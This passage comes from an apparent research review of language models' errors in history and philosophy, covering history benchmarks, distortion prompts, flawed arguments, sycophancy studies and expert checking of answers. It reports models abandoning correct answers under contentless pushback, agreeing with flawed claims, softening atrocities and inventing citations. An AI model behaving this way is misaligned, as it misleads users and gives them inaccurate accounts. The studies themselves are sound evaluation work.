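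| Viewpoint integration | Presenting and connecting scholars' views | 12% | 12% | 8% |
| Academic expression | Writing rigorously | 18% | 45% | 9% |
| Classical writing (essays only) | Including the required parts of the essay | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Temporal reframing (essays only) | Writing as a candidate of the time would | 87% | 85% | 87% |

Penalties explain little of these low scores. Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-235B incurred each type of penalty at most 5% of the time, so their scores were low mostly because of what they left out. Instructions helped some models considerably. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score doubled to 26.0% when the prompt told it to consider what happened, why, when, where, how and to whom, and to list competing views, so it had evidently been omitting material it could produce.

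Some errors concern chronology. The term *huishi*, for the metropolitan examination, became standard only in the Ming and Qing dynasties, but some models loosely equated it with the *shengshi* of the earlier Tang and Song. Other models reached reasonable conclusions without giving the evidence or a correct timeline to support them.

Gao and colleagues conclude from the low scores for viewpoint integration that models can't resolve conflicting records, but their criteria don't fully support this. One question asks what scholars have said about the examinations and social change between the Tang and Song, and an answer earns 5 points for describing the historian Naito Konan's early twentieth-century theory. A model without knowledge of this theory would lose those points however well it weighed conflicting documents. The historians also discarded questions that were too contested for stable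 criteria, so ProHist-Bench contains few of the disputes where such weighing matters most.

### How well the judge matched the historians

Gao and colleagues had six models and human experts mark the same 50 answers, criterion by criterion, to choose a judge. DeepSeek-R1's marks were closest to the experts', with an average correlation of 0.77 (1 would be perfect). That correlation is high enough to distinguish Qwen3-235B from Llama 4 Scout, but not to rank models whose scores differ by only a point or two.

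A correlation also doesn't show whether the judge is too strict, since it would be the same if the judge gave every answer ten points fewer than the historians did. The 50 answers provide little evidence about rare criteria, such as the 97 for viewpoint integration. A version of DeepSeek-R1 was also among the models tested and scored 26.9%, close to the top, and the judge may have favoured answers that resembled its own.

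About 20 history professors and doctoral students also answered questions. Working from memory, they averaged 29.3%, compared with 34.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and 34.0% for Qwen3-235B. With access to sources, the historians averaged 60.7%. The criteria require more detail than most experts can remember, so a score of 30% doesn't mean that a model gets 70% of its history wrong. Gao and colleagues conclude that models are better suited to assisting historians than to working independently. Comparing the models with historians who could consult sources is somewhat unfair, because the models had none. When the researchers did give models passages to consult, they took them from Chinese Wikipedia, which is a poor substitute for a research library.

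### The Polish school exam

Trzoss and colleagues tested models on the Matura exam papers from 2023, 2024 and 2025, which combine short questions about texts, maps and pictures with an essay of at least 600 words. An experienced examiner checked the marking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% overall and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.2%, while the average student scored 44.1%. Even the weakest model placed at the 94th percentile or higher each year. The exam papers and official answers are online, so the models may have seen them in training, although memorisation wouldn't explain why they still failed particular questions.

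The models' total scores were high, but almost all of them did worse on Polish history than on world history. The gap was negligible for the two leaders, but for the other six it ranged from 2.3 to 10.8 percentage points. Grok 4, for example, scored 97.6% on world history and 91.7% on Polish history. The models had the most trouble with questions that involved putting events in order or knowing about twentieth-century Poland, particularly under communism. Students struggled more with questions that combined a picture and a text, which the models handled well.

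Some essay topics presented a claim that a good essay should reject or accept only in part, such as that wars with Turkey contributed most to Poland's decline in the seventeenth century. GPT-5.4 simply agreed with the claim in two-thirds of these essays, which may be a form of sycophancy, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 argued against it in 78%. Each model seems to have written only about nine such essays, so the ranking is uncertain. Essays that took the wrong side got almost the same marks as those that took the right side, averaging 14.68 and 14.69 out of 15.

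### Why both sets of scores can be right

A model can do very well on the Matura and badly on ProHist-Bench because the Matura usually supplies the sources and most of its questions are worth one or two points. For example, a model asked to explain the phrase "Paris is worth a mass" has most of the answer if it connects the phrase with Henri IV's conversion to Catholicism. A ProHist-Bench question might ask how the regular examinations of the Tang dynasty worked at every stage, from the local level to the capital, and provide no sources. The benchmark's reasoning questions have 36 criteria on average, so a correct but general answer that could earn full marks on the Matura could earn less than a third of the points on ProHist-Bench.

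The two sets of scores look more alike when compared with human results. On the Matura, models beat nearly all students, and on ProHist-Bench, the best ones slightly outscored historians who were working from memory. Models compare well with people who can't look things up, but they fall far behind historians who can consult their sources, as historians normally do. School marks also don't measure how well a model argues if an essay on the wrong side loses only a hundredth of a point. The models tested also differ, and ProHist-Bench used systems from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

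### Regions and periods with less text

The gap between Polish and world history is part of a wider pattern. Trzoss and colleagues cite two earlier tests. In HiST-LLM, performance varied considerably between regions and periods, and in HiBenchLLM, models did worse on material from outside the English-speaking world, including French history. In ProHist-Bench, the best models scored above 30% on some well-documented dynasties, such as the Tang, Song and Ming, but all models did worse on the Liao and Jin, which left fewer records.

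Scarce training text is the most likely reason. It would also explain why models trained on large amounts of Chinese text usually did better on ProHist-Bench than Llama 4 Scout. However, models write as fluently about the Liao as about the Tang, so readers have to keep the difference in accuracy in mind themselves. Comparisons between dynasties need particular care, because an accurate paragraph on one may make a poor paragraph on another seem credible.

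### Prompts that ask for a distorted account

Governments and political movements sometimes promote false versions of the past. Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, collected 500 events from 45 countries and regions and wrote two short accounts of each, one following mainstream scholarship and one following a documented distortion. They asked five small or medium-sized models to write about the events in 11 formats, including textbook passages, museum labels and social media posts. They used three other models to judge whether each response was closer to the factual account or the distorted one.

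With neutral prompts, between 10.6% and 31.6% of responses were not, depending on the model. When the prompt explicitly requested the distorted version, the range rose to between 80.7% and 96.9%:

| Model | Neutral prompt | Prompt requesting the distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
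| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

The second column mostly measures whether models follow instructions. A novelist might have good reason to ask for a dictator's version of events, and a model that supplies it hasn't necessarily made a historical error. But some prompts were requests to defend a country against "false accusations", and a user who believed the accusations were false would get a distorted account without warning.

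Responses to neutral prompts are more relevant to ordinary research. Only 0.8% to 4.2% of the non-factual responses endorsed the false version outright. More often, models softened the event or left out its worst facts. Ortu and colleagues give the example of calling a state-made famine "agricultural difficulties". Other responses treated the true and false accounts as equally valid. Social media posts and museum labels were among the worst formats, while fact checks and textbook passages were among the best. Short formats leave less room for detail, and commemorative ones give a writer reasons to soften the account.

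Some responses counted as revisionist may have had other causes. One prompt asked for a museum label about a major industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957. The researchers meant the Kyshtym disaster, in which a tank of nuclear waste exploded, but the prompt didn't name it. The model invented a dam failure, which is factually wrong but doesn't resemble the Soviet cover-up. The figures for individual countries are even less reliable. Seven countries account for 84.2% of the events, and Iran's rate, the highest, is based on one event.

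Ortu and colleagues acknowledge that no professional historians helped to choose the events, write the reference accounts or evaluate the responses. Five people checked 30 responses, and the judges' majority verdict matched theirs 86.2% of the time. This agreement supports the judges' reading of the two accounts, but not the accuracy of the accounts. Specialists might correct some of the accounts, which could change the rates under neutral prompts. Such corrections would be less likely to overturn the contrast between the two kinds of prompt, which is large and appears in all five models.

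## Errors in philosophical argument

An essay can argue badly even if all its sources are real and accurately reported. One example is the first section's argument that Nora must have promised her brother something because she has an obligation to him. A reader can find that mistake without checking any sources because the whole argument is three sentences long. In a ten-page essay, the two claims that together make a mistake may be several pages apart.

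### Six common errors

The examples in the table are invented, apart from the definition of a friend, which comes from an experiment described below.

| Error | Example | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A term shifts its meaning | "A free choice is one that nobody forces on you. Nobody forced Maya to order tea, so her choice was free. A free choice could have gone differently. So nothing had determined that Maya would order tea." | "Free" means unforced at the start and undetermined at the end |
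| A counterexample doesn't meet the definition | Definition: "A friend is a person you like who also likes you." Counterexample: "Tom likes a singer who has never heard of him, and she isn't his friend." | The singer doesn't like Tom, so the definition already excludes her |
| An objection attacks a weaker view | A philosopher argues that promises bind when both parties are free to refuse. Objection: "A promise made at gunpoint doesn't bind anyone." | Her condition already rules out the promise at gunpoint |
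| An objection attacks a side point | An essay in favour of compulsory voting mentions that 41% of a town voted last year. Objection: "It was 44%." | The case for compulsory voting doesn't depend on the figure |
| An objection caricatures the position | A writer argues that the suffering of pigs matters morally. Objection: "She thinks a pig's life is worth as much as a child's." | She made no such comparison |
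| The text has inconsistent commitments | An essay says that only consequences make an action right or wrong. Later it says that lying is wrong even when it has the best consequences. | The two claims can't both be true |

The argument about Maya's tea is hard to fault at first because each sentence is reasonable on one meaning of "free". Writing out the meaning each time shows that the argument assumes an unforced choice could have gone differently. Many philosophers reject that assumption because they think earlier causes can settle what a person chooses without forcing her. A model that writes word by word may easily slip between the two meanings, because both are common in writing about free will and each new sentence still fits the vocabulary of the last.

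The gunpoint objection would work against someone who thought all promises bind. A model that has shortened the philosopher's view to "promises bind", as in the earlier example of a dropped condition, may then refute the shortened version. The reply about pigs goes further and attributes to the writer a claim she never made. A reader who hasn't seen the original text may find both objections persuasive.

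### How a true objection can fail

Philosophers may never agree on whether utilitarianism is correct, but they can often agree on whether a particular objection to it is any good. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, built a collection of objections on this principle. Each entry has a text that defends a position, a critique of that text, and ratings from one or more experts. The 2025 version has 951 rated critiques, and a larger version called LMCA now serves as a benchmark. The experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on seven criteria:

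| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How important the point under attack is to the position |
| Strength | How successfully the critique attacks that point |
| Correctness | How far the critique's claims are true |
| Clarity | How unambiguous the critique is after careful reading |
| Dead weight | How much of the critique has nothing to do with criticising the position (lower is better) |
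| Single issue | How far the critique keeps to one issue, which is a description and not a mark of quality |
| Overall | How good the critique is as a whole |

Correctness is only one of the seven, so a critique can be entirely true and still get a low overall rating. One text in the dataset is a defense of approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like. It includes the claim that voters can express their preferences honestly, without strategy. In the critique, a voter named Alice likes candidates A and B almost equally and hates C. If she is confident that C will lose but fears that B might beat A, she should vote only for A, so approval voting does require her to think strategically.

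Four experts rated this critique between 0.96 and 1.00 for correctness and found nothing superfluous in it, but their overall ratings were only 0.27 to 0.35. The critique doesn't address the text's other arguments, that approval voting is simple and that it stops similar candidates from splitting the vote. The experts rated its centrality at 0.33 to 0.50 and its strength at 0.55 to 0.94. Multiplying each expert's centrality and strength ratings gives 0.21 to 0.34, close to the overall ratings. The correction about the town's turnout would be rated much lower, because its centrality is almost zero.

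A critique can also aim at the centre of a position and miss. Philosophers have long debated whether a conclusion about what someone ought to do can follow from premises that only describe what is the case. One text in the dataset claims to show that it can:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie has a moral duty, or "ought", to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie does have a moral duty to marry Madeline.

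One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated its centrality at 1.00 but its overall quality between 0.00 and 0.05. The first premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, so someone who rejected morality altogether could accept it. A better critique is that the second premise is a moral claim, because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes they ought to do. The experts rated this critique between 0.95 and 1.00.

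Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique an overall score of 0.9, one of its largest mistakes on the dataset. It reasoned that the first premise contains a hidden moral claim in the content of the belief. This confuses reporting a claim with making it, much like the essay that presented Descartes's temporary doubts as his own view. Cooper and colleagues call the failure fairly typical, because the model reached a wrong conclusion without much thought. Showing models a few rated examples first made them reason more thoroughly, which prevented some of these failures but not all.

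About half of the critiques in the dataset came from models, and these were more often weak than the rest. Some made a correct point and then gave an example that showed no understanding of it. The researchers added critiques that their best model judges disagreed about, so the dataset can't show how often a model's objections fail in ordinary use.

Experts also disagreed, mostly about what a text meant. It was also difficult to decide how much background to assume. One text argues that selecting an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique objects that the deaf child would otherwise not have existed, relying on the view that an act is wrong only if it is worse for somebody. Many people find that view appealing, but it has well-known problems, and the experts did not always agree on how much those problems should count against the critique.

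### The Counterexample Game

Philosophers have used counterexamples to test definitions for well over two thousand years. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice is paying back debts. Socrates asks about a man who lends someone a weapon and then, after losing his mind, wants it back. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, tested whether models could improve definitions in this way:

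1. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple definition for each of 20 concepts, including the definition of a friend in the first table.
2. A model described a case that the definition would classify wrongly.
3. The same model in a fresh session, or a different model, revised the definition to deal with the case.
4. The loop returned to step 2 with the revised definition.

A counterexample to a definition describes either something that meets the definition but isn't an instance of the concept, or something that is an instance but doesn't meet the definition. One starting definition was "A game is an activity done for fun." A model replied with a stressed professional poker player who doesn't enjoy playing. All five human raters accepted this counterexample because poker is still a game.

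Other counterexamples failed. Against a definition of "neighbor" that required close proximity, a model described a rural family whose nearest neighbor lived two miles away. The raters rejected the case because two miles can be close in the countryside. Against a definition of "game", a model described children's make-believe without fixed rules. Four of the five raters said this wasn't a game, so the definition correctly excluded it.

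The five raters (Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students) examined 60 counterexamples from early rounds in which Claude Opus 4.5 played both parts. On average, they judged only 32% valid. Pairs of raters agreed on 57% to 78% of the items, so the exact share judged valid depends considerably on the rater. Some disagreements were about the concept itself. For example, it isn't obvious whether a mother who tells her child "You left the milk out again" is accusing the child of doing something wrong.

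Drucker and Mahowald also ran longer games of 50 rounds, switching at random between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The average definition grew from 11 words to 95. The definitions' accuracy rose modestly in the first two rounds and then stopped improving, while the share of valid counterexamples fell from 48% to 9%. These ratings came from Opus 4.5, which was more lenient than the human raters. Letting the models see all the earlier rounds made no real difference.

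A bad counterexample can damage a definition that was fine. If a model accepts the make-believe case, it may add a clause to cover games without rules, and that clause may include activities that aren't games. The longer definitions tended to become lists of special cases, although the instructions prohibited merely listing exceptions. In definitions of "expert", the requirement that an expert understand principles appeared and disappeared about four times per ten-round game.

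A fall in valid counterexamples isn't a bad sign in itself, because a good definition has few. But the models were asked for a new counterexample every round, and a model that can't find a real problem may invent one. Drucker and Mahowald didn't test people on the same task, so we don't know whether they would also run out of good ideas after a few rounds. Still, the results suggest that asking a model to keep improving a definition is unlikely to help after the first few attempts.

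### Probabilities that contradict each other

Inconsistent commitments are easiest to prove when they involve numbers. Cooper and colleagues built ACCoRD to test whether a model's stated probabilities or preferences on conceptual questions are consistent with each other. Separate copies of the model answer related questions, so one answer can't influence another.

Let A be the claim that there are objective moral truths, and B the claim that people can discover some of them. Suppose one copy of the model gives A a probability of 0.30, and another gives "A and B" a probability of 0.35. Whenever A is true, B is either true or false, so

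P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B)

P(A) can't be lower than P(A and B), because P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B). The model gave 0.30 for P(A) and 0.35 for P(A and B), so P(A and not B) would have to be −0.05, but no probability can be below zero. At least one of the model's answers must be wrong, and we can see this without settling whether moral truths exist.

ACCoRD has 18 types of rule like this one. Models wrote nearly 14,000 tests, and the researchers checked and approved the 567 that count towards a model's score. As of August 2026, the best models were well below perfect consistency.

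A model can pass this test and still be wrong. For example, a model that gave A a probability of 0.30 and "A and B" a probability of 0.20 would pass even if both numbers were badly mistaken. Failing is good evidence that neither answer deserves much trust on its own, though it doesn't show which answer to change, and an essay that relied on both would contradict itself.

A more capable model isn't necessarily more consistent. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) reports that models often failed a related set of tests, especially those involving negation, and that larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones. The paper cautions that this doesn't show larger models reason worse overall, because consistency under one rule is only one part of reasoning.

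### The familiar answer to a changed question

Collins and Thorne used the Monty Hall problem to demonstrate overshadowing, the tendency to answer the familiar version of a question instead of the one asked. In the original problem, a game show hides a car behind one of three doors and goats behind the other two. A contestant picks door A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door C to reveal a goat and offers a switch to door B. The contestant should switch, because door A still has a 1/3 chance of hiding the car and door B now has a 2/3 chance.

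Collins and Thorne's version used boxes instead of doors and took place "after the apocalypse", among a few survivors. In that world, a goat that gives milk may be worth more than a car without petrol. The probabilities are the same as before, so box A has a 2/3 chance of containing a goat and box B has a 1/3 chance. A contestant who wants a goat should stay with box A.

Collins and Thorne tested 20 models in April 2025, and all of them advised the contestant to switch. Some mentioned the apocalypse, but only to say that it made no difference. All ten people whose answers they analysed considered that the goat might be the better prize.

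The contrast is striking, but it somewhat overstates how well people did. Collins and Thorne discarded four of the 14 human replies, two for giving no explanation and two for disputing the original solution. The question is also ambiguous, because the survivors "agreed to play the Monty Hall game", and in that game the car is the prize. Advising a switch therefore isn't clearly wrong, though an answer is incomplete if it never considers what the survivors want.

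Two of the other cases are plain mistakes. In 2023, Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. It still recommended switching, although the contestant could look through the doors for the car. Nikhil Anand asked GPT-4o about a dead cat placed in a box with a nuclear isotope, and it gave the cat a 50% chance of being alive. The question resembles Schrödinger's thought experiment, in which the cat starts out alive.

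A philosophical version might change the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one, so that the five are already dead. A model that still weighs five lives against one has competently answered the original problem, but diverting the trolley in the changed version would save no one.

Collins and Thorne argue that models get better at such puzzles mainly because people write about them. ChatGPT later got the glass doors right, presumably after Fraser's version had spread online. But it also got a version right in which the doors were opaque and the goats left droppings on their way in. Collins and Thorne say they don't know how it did this. Its success suggests that the improvement involved more than memorising one altered puzzle. The apocalypse question is now published too, so a fair test of current models would need new variations.

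### Giving up a correct answer

Sycophancy is hard to detect in a philosophical conversation. Philosophers are supposed to change their minds when they meet a good objection, so a model that gives in to the user can look open-minded. The clearest cases are when the model gives in even though the user has offered no reason.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) describes an experiment with three small models from 2024. For each model, the researchers kept only the multiple-choice questions it answered correctly both before and after they swapped the options. They then challenged the answers, sometimes by stating a wrong opinion and sometimes with pushback that had no content. Under the empty pushback, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 38.6% of the answers it had evidently known, compared with 10.7% for Mistral-7B and 0.8% for Gemma-2-9B. Models of roughly similar size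 can therefore differ greatly.

Users usually do give reasons, and bad reasons can mislead a model more than no reasons at all. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested models on probability exercises accompanied by wrong suggestions, presented in three ways. A full justification of the wrong answer, taken from another model's earlier attempt, was by far the most damaging. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best performers without suggestions but were highly vulnerable to these justifications. Skill at solving a problem therefore gives only limited protection against a plausible wrong argument about it.

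Pushback can also help when the first answer was wrong. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that empty challenges to short factual answers made correct answers wrong without fixing wrong ones. By contrast, *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that models with enough room to reason corrected more mistakes than they introduced. The type of question may partly explain the difference, because reasoning can fix a faulty inference but can't easily supply a fact the model doesn't know. On this evidence, a user who challenges a philosophical argument should let the model answer at length and judge the reason it gives for any change.

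A model can also disagree so politely that the user doesn't notice. Suppose a user writes that David Hume thought moral conclusions follow from facts alone. The model might praise this as an insightful reading and add two sentences later that Hume is usually associated with the opposite view. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) describes ambiguous pushback of this kind in five languages. In a study with 300 people, the structure and phrasing of the pushback were related to how well it corrected their beliefs.

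The first section mentioned evidence that training on human ratings rewards agreement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises more mixed results. A 2022 study found that large models already agreed with users' opinions before this training, which neither increased nor removed the tendency. A 2023 repeat of the test found little or no sycophancy in OpenAI models without later training. Later training probably contributes to sycophancy, but it is unlikely to be the only cause.

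### Seeing what matters in a moral case

All these errors concern how a model handles an argument it already has. Moral reasoning also requires first noticing which facts matter. A person who finds a stranger injured in the street sees at once that the injury matters and the day of the week doesn't. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) argue that most evaluations of moral reasoning don't test this step, because they use short dilemmas that contain little except morally important facts.

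In each of two experiments, six models and a group of non-experts read 12 short scenarios, identified the morally relevant features, weighed them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and listed what further information would be useful. In each experiment, almost 600 members of the public then compared pairs of answers.

The first experiment used scenarios from published research. The models did at least as well as the non-experts on all five tasks. For the second, the researchers took unpublished stories, removed morally loaded language and left in irrelevant details. They also added answers from professional philosophers.

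Kilov and colleagues report the results as log-odds. The table converts the results for identifying relevant features into each model's expected win rate in comparisons with the non-experts, where 50% is a tie.

| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
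| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

On the new scenarios, no model did clearly better than the non-experts at identifying which features mattered, and three did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash were also worse at weighing the features. The models and the non-experts were about equally good at explaining why features mattered and at reaching conclusions. A model may therefore reason competently about the wrong features, and a reader who checks only the reasoning won't notice.

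The differences are moderate, although Kilov and colleagues call the change a "striking reversal". Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet would win about four comparisons in ten. The new scenarios were both absent from the training text and full of distracting detail, so the experiment can't show which caused the decline. GPT-4o edited the new scenarios, which may have given it an advantage. The researchers also chose the best non-expert response to each scenario, so the non-experts' answers were better than average.

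Professional philosophers did no better than the non-experts on any of the tasks. This might mean that philosophical training doesn't help with everyday moral problems, or that the public doesn't recognise a more careful answer. In the second case, the experiment measures how convincing an answer is to ordinary readers more than how good it is. The models are all old, so the method is more useful than the ranking.

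### Do models lack the skill or fail to use it?

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Joe Carlsmith distinguishes an AI's capability to do the kind of philosophy people would endorse on reflection from its disposition to do it. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, expects sufficiently advanced AI to have the capability by default, since a system better than people at everything will also be better at philosophy. He therefore considers disposition the main challenge.

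His central example is manipulation. A very capable AI system may have to decide whether a new way of presenting a choice to someone would be manipulative. It might predict exactly how people would extend the concept to this case and still not act on that prediction. Training the right disposition could be especially hard in philosophy, and above all in ethics, because no experiment shows which answer is right.

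Others who work on AI safety think that current models still lack the more basic ability to choose the right concepts for a question and use them precisely, and doubt that training on more philosophy textbooks would be enough. The two sides expect different things from ordinary progress in AI, but they disagree less than it may seem, because Carlsmith is talking about future systems and accepts that people may need the capability sooner than it arrives by default.

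One way to test these explanations on current models is to see whether a better prompt or more time to think removes an error. If it does, the model probably had the skill and wasn't using it. Sycophancy fits this description well, because the small Llama model had given the correct answers before it abandoned them. Unused ability would also explain why rated examples made models judge critiques more carefully, and why Claude Sonnet 4.5 doubled its score on the history test after the prompt listed what a good answer should cover.

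Other errors persist even when the instructions warn against them, as with the lists of exceptions that models produced in Drucker and Mahowald's game. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering. Six of the thinking versions were slightly better at ranking critiques, three were worse and one was the same. The researchers' best guess is that developers train this mode mainly on mathematics and code, and that the benefit doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. These results are evidence that the models lack a skill, and they suggest that progress in subjects where answers can be checked won't automatically bring equal progress in philosophy.

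Still, newer models are generally better at judging arguments. On Cooper and colleagues' measure of ranking errors, where lower is better and random guessing scores 0.173, a GPT-4 model from early 2024 scored 0.152 and GPT-5 scored 0.080. Scores on the team's later index of conceptual reasoning have also risen steadily since late 2024. These gains support Carlsmith's expectation, unless developers achieved them by training specifically on philosophical argument, which outsiders can't easily check.

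Carlsmith's forecast about capability may well be right in the long run. But his main argument for it is nearly true by definition, because it concerns a system that already surpasses people at everything, and it gives no date. The models people now use for essays agree too readily with the user and also make conceptual mistakes, such as confusing a report of someone's belief with a moral claim. Asking a question neutrally, without revealing a preferred answer, removes much of the first problem but doesn't fix the second.

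## What experts notice and what they miss

Domain experts, people with research experience in the exact subject of a text, pay more attention to some kinds of errors than others. In the study that produced Mixtral's wrong answers about rotor noise and diffractive optics, the scientists readily noticed when the model had misunderstood their papers. Hardly any of them noticed false citation details until they were given a checklist that covered such details.

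### Building a list of errors

Martin-Boyle and colleagues studied how scientists judge a model's answers in practice. They began with two scientists, who wrote 68 questions about their own papers. One asked 28 questions about five papers on aeroacoustics (the study of noise from moving air), and the other asked 40 about four papers on testing materials without damaging them. The scientists commented on each answer and labelled its faults. The developer of the question-answering system, a specialist in language software, also labelled the faults in all 68 answers.

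This produced 49 labels. The scientists and the developer had 20 in common, while 14 came only from the developer and 15 only from the scientists. The developer's labels often concerned whether the system had extracted information correctly, such as "missed information from table". The scientists had labels for answers that were vague, inconsistent or misleading. They also recorded good qualities, such as "thorough", where the developer wrote only "no issues".

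One answer about the testing of a microphone array correctly reported that eight of its 185 microphones had needed replacing. The scientist called the answer accurate but incomplete, because it left out the main early test, which had taught the engineers most of what they learned, and labelled the omission an error of chronology. The developer also marked crucial information as missing, but didn't connect it with the order of the tests.

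The whole team then met three times and sorted the labels into 20 error patterns in seven categories: incorrect answers, invented content, incomplete answers, misread questions, poor synthesis of several papers, formatting problems and system failures. They dropped the label "misleading" because almost any error can mislead a reader.

### Ten scientists read about their own papers

Ten more scientists from NASA's Langley Research Center, with 10 to 45 years of research experience, then tried out the list. Each chose three of their own papers and asked 12 questions, three about each paper and three about all of them together.

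In a two-hour session, each scientist began with an unprimed review, reading the answers for the first time and thinking aloud about faults in them without a list of errors to look for. They then did a checklist review, using more than 30 questions based on the error patterns, such as whether the pages and tables mentioned in the answer existed and whether every detail of a citation was correct. The table shows how many of the ten scientists identified some of the errors at each stage.

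| Error | Unprimed | With checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterprets the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Gets details wrong | 8 | 2 |
| Misses the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Misreads the question | 8 | 1 |
| Discusses each paper in isolation | 8 | 1 |
| Credits information to the wrong paper | 3 | 2 |
| Ignores a whole paper | 1 | 2 |
| Invents page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invents numerical data | 1 | 0 |
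| Gives false citation details | 1 | 8 |

The right-hand column seems to count only scientists who hadn't already mentioned the error, since no row adds up to more than ten. All ten scientists had already found misinterpretations without the checklist, so the zero for that error isn't evidence against the checklist.

The figure of eight scientists who found false citation details with the checklist is uncertain, because it comes from the paper's table and the text names only five. Either number is much higher than the one scientist who noticed a false detail without the checklist, and that scientist did so by chance, on seeing errors in his or her own name.

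Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the scientists didn't know models often invent citation details, and that checking those details takes time. The scientists may also have had little reason to look closely at the references, because they were reading about their own papers and already knew where the information came from.

These counts don't show what share of the errors the scientists caught, because each scientist read different answers and nobody compiled a complete list of the errors in them. Only one scientist noticed invented numbers, but we can't tell whether the others missed them or their answers contained none.

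### How the scientists tested the answers

The scientists planned their questions as tests. One mixed easy parts with very hard ones, and another tested for sycophancy by writing misleading questions to see whether the system would go along with them. All ten compared the answers with the papers. They were strict about numbers, tables, figures and equations, and one checked whether information came from the main text or from a figure. Since they were this careful elsewhere, general carelessness doesn't explain why they mostly ignored the citations.

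Experts also used knowledge that the papers didn't spell out. One scientist asked about the benefits of a safety system during "nominal operation", meaning normal running. The system engages only in a crash, which isn't normal running, but Mixtral didn't recognise the conflict. A reader outside the field could compare every sentence of the answer with the paper and still miss the conflict.

When an answer surprised them, the scientists sometimes reconsidered their own questions. One decided that the question was ambiguous and the answer might be a reasonable response to it. This is a good habit, because a reader who expects one answer may mark a legitimate alternative as an error.

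The scientists disagreed about what makes an answer good. Most liked it when the system admitted that it didn't know something, and one called this "a very virtuous response", but others found it frustrating when they expected a definite answer. Some wanted full technical detail, which others found too wordy. Eight of the ten complained of wordiness, but that number depends much more on taste than the number who found misinterpretations does.

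### How much did the checklist help?

Every scientist did the unprimed review first and the checklist review second, and there was no control group. Some of the new errors might therefore have turned up on any second reading. To separate the effect of the checklist from the effect of rereading, the researchers could have asked half the scientists to reread the answers without a checklist.

There is some reason to think the checklist mattered. Apart from false citation details, no specific error in the full list was newly found by more than three scientists, and a simple rereading would probably have produced a more even spread. However, most of the scientists had already mentioned several of the other errors, which left little room for those counts to rise. The checklist may also have helped only by giving the scientists the extra task of looking up citations, without making them better at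 judging the rest of the answer.

The checklist had no specific questions about some of the errors the scientists found during the unprimed review. Two scientists found invented equations, three found invented technical properties, and three found false claims about matters outside the papers. The checklist didn't ask about these errors because they hadn't come up in the first 68 answers, so a reader who used only the checklist might have missed them. The scientists also found the checklist tiring, which could be a serious problem with a long essay.

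It is unclear how far the results apply to other readers and models. Ten scientists from one institution are a small and unusual group. Mixtral is an old model that made many obvious mistakes, which may have kept the scientists alert. A newer model with fewer errors could give readers less to correct but also make them less careful.

### Experts in history and philosophy

All 13 experts in the two phases worked in science or engineering. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that humanities scholars might add anachronism to the checklist, which covers whether a timeline is complete but not whether an idea belongs to its period. They also expect the standard for a satisfactory answer to differ in fields where several interpretations of the same evidence can be valid.

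The experts who judged answers set in 1914 disagreed with one another about a substantial share of the items, as did the raters in the Counterexample Game (both are described earlier). But agreement doesn't measure how many errors an expert finds, because when two experts disagree about a supposed error, one may have missed it or the other may have flagged something that wasn't an error.

A better test would be to plant known errors in essays and count how many the experts find. Researchers could then vary the length of the essays, the smoothness of the prose and the time allowed. The NASA study offers only hints about these effects. Several scientists said that wordy answers made it harder to find the relevant information. The scientists also had only two hours for 12 answers, or ten minutes each, including the checklist. This might explain why they prioritized technical claims over citations,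 but the study didn't test whether they would check more if they had longer.

### Reviewers who had already studied the question

Experts may be better at judging a whole paper if they have spent months on the same research question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used this idea to test AI agents:

1. They took the central question from an unpublished paper that its authors had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.
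2. They gave the question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days to work, $3,000 for using the model, and additional computing power for experiments.
3. The original authors reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

The agent could search the web, but it couldn't find the authors' results there.

They did this with two papers. One was about whether a model's personality can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the numbers that training adjusts. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because the data have changed. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers.

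| Criterion | Personality paper | Data-change paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
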